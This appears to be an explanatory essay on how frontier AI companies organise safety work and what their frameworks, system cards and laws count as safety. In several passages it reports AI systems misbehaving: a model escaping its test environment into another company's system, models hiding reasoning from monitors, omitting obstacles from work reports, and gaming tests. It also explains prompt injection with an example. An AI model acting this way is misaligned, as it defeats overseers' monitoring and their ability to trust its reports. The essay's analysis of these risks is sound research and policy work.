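# How AI Companies Organise Safety Work, and What They Count as Safety

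## What did Altman mean by a company that mostly thinks about safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, hold a conversation or analyse a contract without separate training for each task. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies use "safety" to mean finding out what harm a model could do and preventing it. This ranges from testing whether a chatbot will help to make a nerve agent to guarding the servers that hold the model. A company can give these jobs to a separate department or leave them with the teams that build the models, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about which is better.

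Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a short and much broader account of the work in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 18 March 2024 as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#419* (2024). Fridman had been asking about bias in Google's Gemini model, then moved on to "the bigger question of safety" and asked how OpenAI keeps a model from doing crazy, dangerous things. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman answered that there will come a point where that is "mostly what we think about, the whole company". He said it was not as if OpenAI had one safety team, and that shipping GPT-4, released a year earlier, took the whole company. Fridman suggested that most employees would be thinking about safety, "or at least to some degree". Altman replied, "Broadly defined. Yes."

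Fridman then asked for the full, broad definition of safety. Altman named state actors trying to steal the model, the technical work of alignment, societal impacts and economic impacts. When Fridman asked how hard governments were trying to get into OpenAI, Altman said only "They're trying", and agreed that the attempts would probably increase.

The exchange lasts less than two minutes. In notes published a week later on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Altman gave no specifics on safety, though Fridman was not asking for any. Altman's remark was an off-the-cuff forecast with no date, and it does not establish company policy.

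### The four items, and one that is missing

Theft, which Altman put first, is a security problem. Security means protecting models, code and infrastructure from theft, tampering and intrusion by outsiders, insiders or the company's own AI agents. In an ordinary case, an engineer types a password into a fake login page, which gives a stranger access to the machines that hold the model. Thieves most want the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output, because anyone who copies them effectively has the model.

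Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, an AI assistant asked to tidy a mailbox might delete the only copy of a lease, which nobody wanted, even though nobody had attacked the system. A milder failure is sycophancy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's tendency to flatter or validate its users even when that means giving them false or harmful information.

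Altman gave no examples of societal or economic impacts, but people losing work to automation would be an obvious one. Unlike the other two kinds of harm, these can occur when the model does exactly what its user wants and no one has stolen it. Altman had also used the wide sense of safety earlier in the interview. He praised Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for taking seriously "the safety concerns, broadly speaking", and included the technology's effect on society among them.

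Altman's list leaves out misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, as when a scammer has a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from the victim's bank. The omission is odd because OpenAI had written about misuse for years. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) treats misuse as a main part of the company's safety work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, lists "serious risk of misuse" first among the dangers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published after the interview, also puts misuse first in its list of failures. Altman most likely left it out because he was talking without notes. A stolen model is also one route to misuse, since a thief can remove the developer's protections.

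Those protections are safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model in use, such as refusal training, filters, account bans and restricted access. The chatbot's refusal to write the bank letter is a safeguard, and so is the company's closing the account of the person who keeps asking. Safeguards come closest to the protective "layer" in Fridman's original question. OpenAI describes stacking several of them, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that all would have to fail before an incident occurred.

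### Three claims in one answer

Altman said that safety takes up more of the company as models grow stronger, that the work is spread across teams, and that it covers more than alignment. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A company could triple its safety staff but keep them all in one department, or it could involve every team in safety but define safety only as keeping the chatbot polite.

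The breadth of Altman's definition matters most for testing the rest of his claim, because it determines what counts as safety. OpenAI's newsroom shows how broadly the word can be used. In November 2026 its *Safety* page listed both a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers. The newsroom has a separate heading for security, although theft of the model was the first thing Altman thought of when Fridman asked him to define safety. Under such a broad definition, and with Fridman's qualifier "at least to some degree", an engineer who fills in a checklist before a launch is already thinking about safety, so the claim is nearly impossible to disprove. It becomes interesting only if "mostly" refers to something countable, such as staff, working hours or computing power, and if the definition stays fixed during the count.

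Altman did have a reason for wanting a broad definition. About fifteen minutes later, Fridman asked whether he was afraid of losing control of the AGI itself, and Altman said that was "not my top worry". He called a model's escape onto the internet a "theatrical risk" and said that a large group of well-meaning safety researchers had become so absorbed in this problem that other significant risks had dropped out of the discussion. He added that the problem was very hard, and that OpenAI needed to work on it and had great people doing so. Mowshowitz thought the word "theatrical" was a tactic for dismissing the loss of human control and called the framing "strategically hostile", but he agreed that less dramatic ways of losing control get too little attention.

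By the autumn of 2026 Altman was talking about safety very differently. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the system is safe enough. The case has to cover whether people can control and monitor the model, and whether it is aligned with human intent. By then an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment during an evaluation and got into another company's system, which Altman described as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman had told Fridman in 2024 that losing control might one day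 be his top worry again. So his remark that year about a company that mostly thinks about safety is a poor guide to his present priorities, even if he would still define safety as broadly.

It is less clear what Altman meant by spreading the work. A central safety team works mainly on safety and has its own leadership. Embedded safety work is done by people in research and product teams, who report to those teams' leaders. A hospital has both kinds of work. Its infection-control department sets the rules and inspects the wards, and its nurses clean their hands between patients as part of nursing. "It's not like you have one safety team" could mean that OpenAI had no central safety team, or that it had several and they were not enough.

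The second meaning better fits the facts of March 2024. OpenAI then had a dedicated safety team, Superalignment, and had pledged it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The company dissolved that team two months after the interview, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) recounts, and has reorganised its safety staff several times since. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated with model development and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

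The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes how each arrangement can fail, in discussing the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the model. When specialists in several teams share the work, each team may see only part of the risk, and regulators or staff have no named team to hold responsible for a decision.

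Altman's one piece of evidence, the GPT-4 launch, does little to settle the question. Most of a young company would probably help release its flagship model, whatever its views on safety. Altman did not say how much of the effort on the GPT-4 launch went into preventing harm rather than making the product work.

### Why stronger models might need more safety work

Altman offered no argument for his forecast that safety would come to occupy the whole company. There are several reasons to expect at least the amount of safety work to grow. The plainest is that stronger models can do more dangerous things. A developer whose model knows no biology does not need safeguards against biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop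 such weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. The same group found that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Such discoveries can help attackers break into the software as well as help defenders repair it.

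Many developers have committed in advance to extra work if a model has such abilities. They set out these commitments in a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. The level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt is called a capability threshold. Setting it in advance means the company chooses the limit before it has a schedule to protect. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold,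 The Next Web reported. Such a finding creates work for testers, engineers who build safeguards, and security staff who must keep the model from being stolen.

It also creates work for whoever writes the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The card is similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine, except that the developer usually decides what to include.

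More users mean more safety work, even when a model's abilities stay the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. If each of them had ten conversations a week and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 7,000 bad conversations a week, far too many for a few people to investigate by hand. A test of 100,000 conversations would probably miss a failure that rare.

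Autonomy also adds to safety work, because an AI agent's mistakes directly affect the systems it connects to, whereas a user can read a bad answer and ignore it. The Singapore document includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records that someone can audit, and making sure that a person can interrupt it. Somebody has to build each of these into the product and check that it works. Testing has also become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so a developer has to do more to reach the same confidence in a result.

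Altman expected attempts to steal models to grow, presumably because more capable models are more valuable to steal. The industry had a poor record of protecting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites a study of how well AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises. They did best on marking AI-made content, such as with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights.

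All of this supports the view that safety work will grow in absolute terms, but Altman's forecast was about its share of the company. If a developer doubles its safety effort while tripling everything else, that share shrinks. Automation could also let a company do far more safety work with hardly any more people. Safety might then take up most of the company's computing before it became "mostly what we think about" for its staff. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to help develop content policy and make moderation decisions, and looks for safety methods that improve as models do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. However, human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system, and checking it is also safety work.

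## What do developers count as safety?

Frontier developers explain what they mean by safety mainly in their safety frameworks and system cards. The frameworks cover only a few severe dangers, while the tests in the system cards cover many other harms. A company may therefore treat a harm as a safety issue and measure it carefully without having promised to withhold a model that scores badly on it. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws covering some of the dangers in the frameworks.

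### The dangers with thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would.

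OpenAI was still rating models in these categories in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings on those two models. Both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also met the High threshold for self-improvement, which no earlier OpenAI model released outside the company had met.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had a category for persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe or do. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for everything else. It dropped the category in April 2025, when it introduced five tests for deciding which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and the harm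 has to be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit, and that it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Persuasion most plausibly fails the last test, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents have time to answer it. That reasoning is weaker in the final days before an election, because a country cannot easily rerun the vote.

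OpenAI also narrowed the framework by moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, which are dangers it studies but has set no thresholds for. The list also includes a model copying itself to other computers, hiding its abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* explains the changes as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

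This left misalignment without a category of its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to a Critical rating. Presumably OpenAI thought a misaligned model would need hacking skills to do much damage inside a well-guarded company. In 2026 OpenAI had to settle its response, because GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by malicious users or by the model itself.

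The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, including one for misalignment. This threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A model crosses it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

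Two more thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace an expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from perhaps a few hundred in the world.

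The remaining threshold is for automated research, though Anthropic for now measures only the automation of AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they would make a ninefold gain, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because the earlier text could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

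Anthropic has changed its list of thresholds several times since 2023. In March 2025 it added one for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The policy at that time addressed misalignment through the research thresholds. Once a model crossed the relevant threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The older thresholds also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the current four do not mention.

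None of the four thresholds is specifically about hacking, the category in which OpenAI's models have their highest rating. Yet hacking is one of the main reasons that Anthropic gives the public a more restricted form of one of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

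Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the next version dealt with misuse and with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want in order to hide different aims.

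Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. It covers severe risks from highly capable models and leaves other risks to Google's other responsibility policies. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, the company merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, since a model that does a company's AI research has unusually good opportunities to sabotage it. Google DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. It reserves its original thresholds, the critical capability levels, for threats that need what Google DeepMind (2025) called the most rigorous governance.

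The other large developers started with shorter lists. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Meta's, from the same month, began with only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In August 2025 xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it capped how often a model could lie at less than half of the cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. That limit is lenient, but companies rarely set any number for deception. These lists can change. All twelve companies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have a procedure for updating their policies.

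### What the system cards add

System cards cover far more than Preparedness assessments. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, the Preparedness assessment starts on page 71, in the tenth chapter. The earlier chapters cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health, factual errors, alignment, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

OpenAI tests its models for everyday harms using difficult conversations, based on real use, that its existing models had handled badly. It runs these tests without outer layers of protection, such as filters, to see how the model itself behaves. The resulting error rates are much higher than users would see. In some of the hardest conversations, which concern self-harm and violence, the model has to notice a pattern across messages because no single message shows that anything is wrong.

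OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers than for adults. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model is supposed to refuse romantic role-play and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports scores in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a separate card for a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse.

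Mental health has become a larger part of these reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support. It reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a mental health benchmark and a further set of tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers.

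The chapter on robustness shows how security and misuse can overlap. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to forward its user's emails. In one of OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21 per cent of the injections, down from 3.77 per cent. An agent that reads thousands of hostile pages would still probably fail on some of them.

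In its alignment tests, OpenAI looks for deception, disobedience and attempts to game the test itself. One test gives the model a broken search tool, presumably to see whether it admits that the search failed. OpenAI also looks for what it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored when it should be thinking about the task. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Oversight gaming is similar to reward hacking, an older term for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model told to fix a program might edit the tests so that they pass.

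Developers sometimes release models despite bad results of this kind. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model was better aligned overall. It did the same in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz also objected that similar scores on most other alignment tests did not reassure him, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

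However, alignment requirements can delay a model's use inside the company. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the escape from its test environment.

Anthropic defines alignment somewhat differently. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception. If a model helps a fraudster write fake invoices, the fraudster has misused the model and, on Anthropic's account, the model has also behaved in a misaligned way. Adding one company's misuse failures to another's alignment failures could therefore count the same kind of event twice.

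Anthropic's cards also contain chapters that OpenAI's lack. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 had tests for child safety, social bias, reward hacking and political even-handedness (whether the model treats opposing political views with equal care). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has no heading for political bias in the nine chapters before the Preparedness assessment.

Anthropic also reports on model welfare, which concerns the model's possible interests. The subject can bear on ordinary product decisions. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded welfare concerns about the first version of some safeguards on the development of frontier language models. It later changed the safeguards to trigger a switch to an Opus model. Whether any of this counts as safety depends on whether a model can be harmed, but the rest of the card does not depend on the answer.

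Google splits the material between a short model card and a separate report on the dangers its framework covers. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives results from automated tests of content safety, tone and unjustified refusals, and reports that the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety. None of the frameworks described above covers child safety, but Google still requires a model to pass a test for it before release.

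### Google DeepMind's four kinds of harm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted harms from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on what goes wrong and who, if anyone, intends it.

An AI agent that orders medicines for a pharmacy could cause harm in four ways. If a thief persuades it to send opioids to a false address, that is misuse. If the agent knows that the pharmacist wants to approve every order but forges the approvals to save time, it is misaligned, because it knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. If it misreads a decimal point and orders ten times too much insulin, it has made a mistake. A structural harm could occur if the agents of a thousand pharmacies all stocked up on one antibiotic after rumours of a shortage, and hospitals ran out. Each agent would have done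 what its owner wanted, so fixing any one of them would not have prevented the shortage.

Shah and colleagues concentrated on misuse and misalignment, because both involve an adversary, human or AI, that may adapt to each new defence. They thought ordinary engineering practice, such as testing a system and introducing it gradually, could deal with much of the risk from mistakes. The paper leaves aside structural risks, which would need changes in norms, incentives and institutions that a single developer cannot make.

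The frameworks' thresholds likewise mostly concern misuse and misalignment. The system cards also cover mistakes, such as factual errors and bad medical advice. Structural harms hardly appear in either, although they include most of what Altman called economic impacts. Anthropic comes closest to addressing them with its research threshold, which it justifies partly by the danger of rapid disruptions to the global balance of power.

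Teenage safety does not fit the division neatly. A lonely 15-year-old who comes to depend on a chatbot is not misusing it, and the chatbot may be following its instructions exactly. The harm might come from a mistake by the model or a bad choice by the company that designed the product. The division is based on the assumption that the developer has good intentions, so it has no obvious place for a product that works as designed and harms its users.

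### Nine posts on a safety page

The labels on OpenAI's news posts give a small indication of how the company uses the word "safety" from day to day. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI's Safety page showed nine recent posts, six of them labelled "Safety". Five of those six covered a tool for stopping AI workloads, protections for teenagers, an update to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), a report on influence operations, and an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The sixth was titled "Broad access through consistent standards".

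The remaining three had other labels. OpenAI used "Product" for the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, which it described as advancing "aligned cybersecurity agents", and "Publication" for a GPT-6.1 Terra system card addendum. It used "Security" for its post on how it detects misalignment in frontier models.

By Google DeepMind's categories, the post on detecting misalignment is the clearest case of misalignment among the nine, but it is labelled "Security" rather than safety. That label is reasonable, because catching an AI agent that misbehaves inside a company is much like catching a dishonest employee. Both have legitimate access, and investigators look for suspicious actions in the logs. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term it applies to "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

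After dropping persuasion from the framework, OpenAI said it would investigate influence operations, and it files the results, including the post on influence operations, under safety. These investigations can begin only once somebody is using a model, and OpenAI no longer promises to assess a new model's persuasive power before release and add safeguards if that power is too great.

Labels like these are a poor way to measure a company's interest in safety. Counting only the posts that OpenAI labels "Safety" gives six of the nine on the page and leaves out the one on misalignment. Counting all nine includes the launch of what is presumably a commercial product. None of the nine titles mentions jobs or the economy.

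### What the law now covers

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, which helps explain why the lists in those laws resemble the companies' own. Legislators have added numbers and duties that companies cannot change by publishing a new version of their frameworks.

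California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

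- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe requires far fewer victims than the companies' own definitions do. If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a port's computers and did $2 billion of property damage, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53. The damage would have to be at least fifty times as great to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI calls severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI made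 a similar separation in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026) and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

The words "single incident" exclude harm spread over many separate incidents. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to 10,000 people in separate conversations might do more harm than the attack on the port, but each conversation would be its own incident. The advice would probably not be among the listed kinds of conduct either. California covers some of these cases in a separate law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

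New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" somewhat differently, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's seriously criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that largely adopted California's approach.

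The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

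OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, months after removing persuasion from its own framework. It therefore has to assess, for European regulators, a danger very similar to the one it removed. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Which harms can hold up a release?

In the table below, "threshold" means that the company has said a test result can trigger required safeguards or delay a release. "Reported" means that the company publishes results but its framework sets no threshold for them. A dash means that the harm has no clear place in the documents described above. The labels "threshold" and "reported" do not show how strictly a company keeps its promise. Anthropic, for example, separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit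 to following alone.

| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | California, New York, EU |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied, no threshold | No current threshold | Threshold | California, New York, EU |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No separate threshold, but restricts the public model | Threshold | California and New York if the model acts without oversight; EU |
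| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, merged with misalignment | No separate category |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Tests before wide internal use; otherwise reported | Threshold | Threshold | California, New York, EU |
| Mass persuasion or manipulation | Dropped in 2025; usage rules and investigations | No separate threshold | Threshold since 2025 | EU |
| Child and teenage safety | Reported | Reported | Launch threshold for child safety | Separate laws |
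| Political bias | — | Reported | — | — |
| Model welfare | — | Reported | — | — |
| Jobs and the economy | Separate research | Separate research | Named as structural, then set aside | Only through the EU's broad definition |

Model theft, the first item on Altman's list, has no row in the table because the companies treat it as a route to other harms. Anthropic thinks developers should protect a model's weights better as its weapons abilities increase. Theft of a model that could do nothing dangerous would be a commercial loss but hardly a safety problem.

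The societal impacts Altman mentions are spread across several rows of the table. One of the three companies has a threshold for manipulation, and the effects of chatbots on teenagers are covered mostly in system cards. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns outside its framework. Economic impacts are treated least as a safety issue. None of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for the number of people a model might put out of work. OpenAI's website lists economic research in the Research menu, while the Safety menu contains its safety approach, deployment safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency.

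## Should safety be defined broadly or narrowly?

A broad definition of safety would cover most of the harms that developers already test for, and a narrow one would cover little beyond the catastrophes in their frameworks. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?* They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on preventing biased hiring software, leaked medical records and engineered pandemics. They contrast this with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophes from future systems, and argue that many researchers endorse the broad definition but act on the narrow one.

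Even the broad definition excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over an AI system, or on how AI could make people's lives better, unless the research aims to reduce harm.

### Shared causes and shared tools

The best argument for a broad definition is that very different harms can have the same cause. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, a language model can both produce hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training text contained both. A developer can therefore use the same tools against both problems, such as filters on the training text and classifiers that screen the model's answers. Some catastrophes would also be larger versions of familiar harms. An AI system that permanently undermined democracy might do so through the kind of misinformation researchers already study.

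Researchers can also experiment on present systems and check the results, whereas claims about future systems depend on the assumption that lessons from present ones will carry over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, under the narrow definition, two teams could do the same experiment and only the work of the team that mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research. Meanwhile, people who lose a job because of a biased algorithm or follow bad medical advice need help now.

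Engineers have long defined safety broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers and sorts the risks they address into eight types. The most common is noise and outliers, as when a vision system misreads a dirty road sign. The paper compares work on such risks to safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power. It also argues that tying AI safety to human extinction may put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that the narrow focus sidelines the engineers who already do safety work.

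The review shows that a large engineering literature exists, but the review is a poor guide to how the whole field divides its effort. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, using "safe", "robust" and "align" as key terms. They left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, and may have missed research that companies published themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not want engineering to define the field, because that would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

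Researchers also share tools less than the argument for breadth suggests. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to help classify 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, which has traditionally studied bias and injustice. They found that 95.4 per cent did not engage seriously with the other field. The two fields engaged with each other most often on how to teach models human values. None of the 59 papers that best combined the two fields' problems dealt with resistance to deliberate attacks, compared with a fifth of the papers that kept to one field. Either the technical tools transfer poorly between the fields or few researchers have tried to transfer them.

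### What a narrow definition protects

In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House discussed what AI safety should include. According to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, one attendee worried that a broad definition would group content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing biological weapons, which is not. A politician who sees safety as "woke AI" might then vote against both. But Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that "catastrophic risk" is not neutral either, and mainly serves particular commercial and political interests.

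The more serious worry is that if everything harmful is a safety problem, the word no longer helps a manager decide what to work on first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition removes only the automatic priority of catastrophic risk, and that work on catastrophes should still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it does not, so researchers who fear a catastrophe have good reason to expect less money if this view prevails.

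Their reply also assumes that an organisation can judge projects by how much harm they prevent. Suppose a chatbot fault contributes to 100 deaths a year, and an AI-assisted attack that would kill 100,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. But the company can learn about the fault from complaints and court cases. Its estimate for the attack could easily be ten times too high or too low, so a manager who has to show progress by December will probably fix the chatbot.

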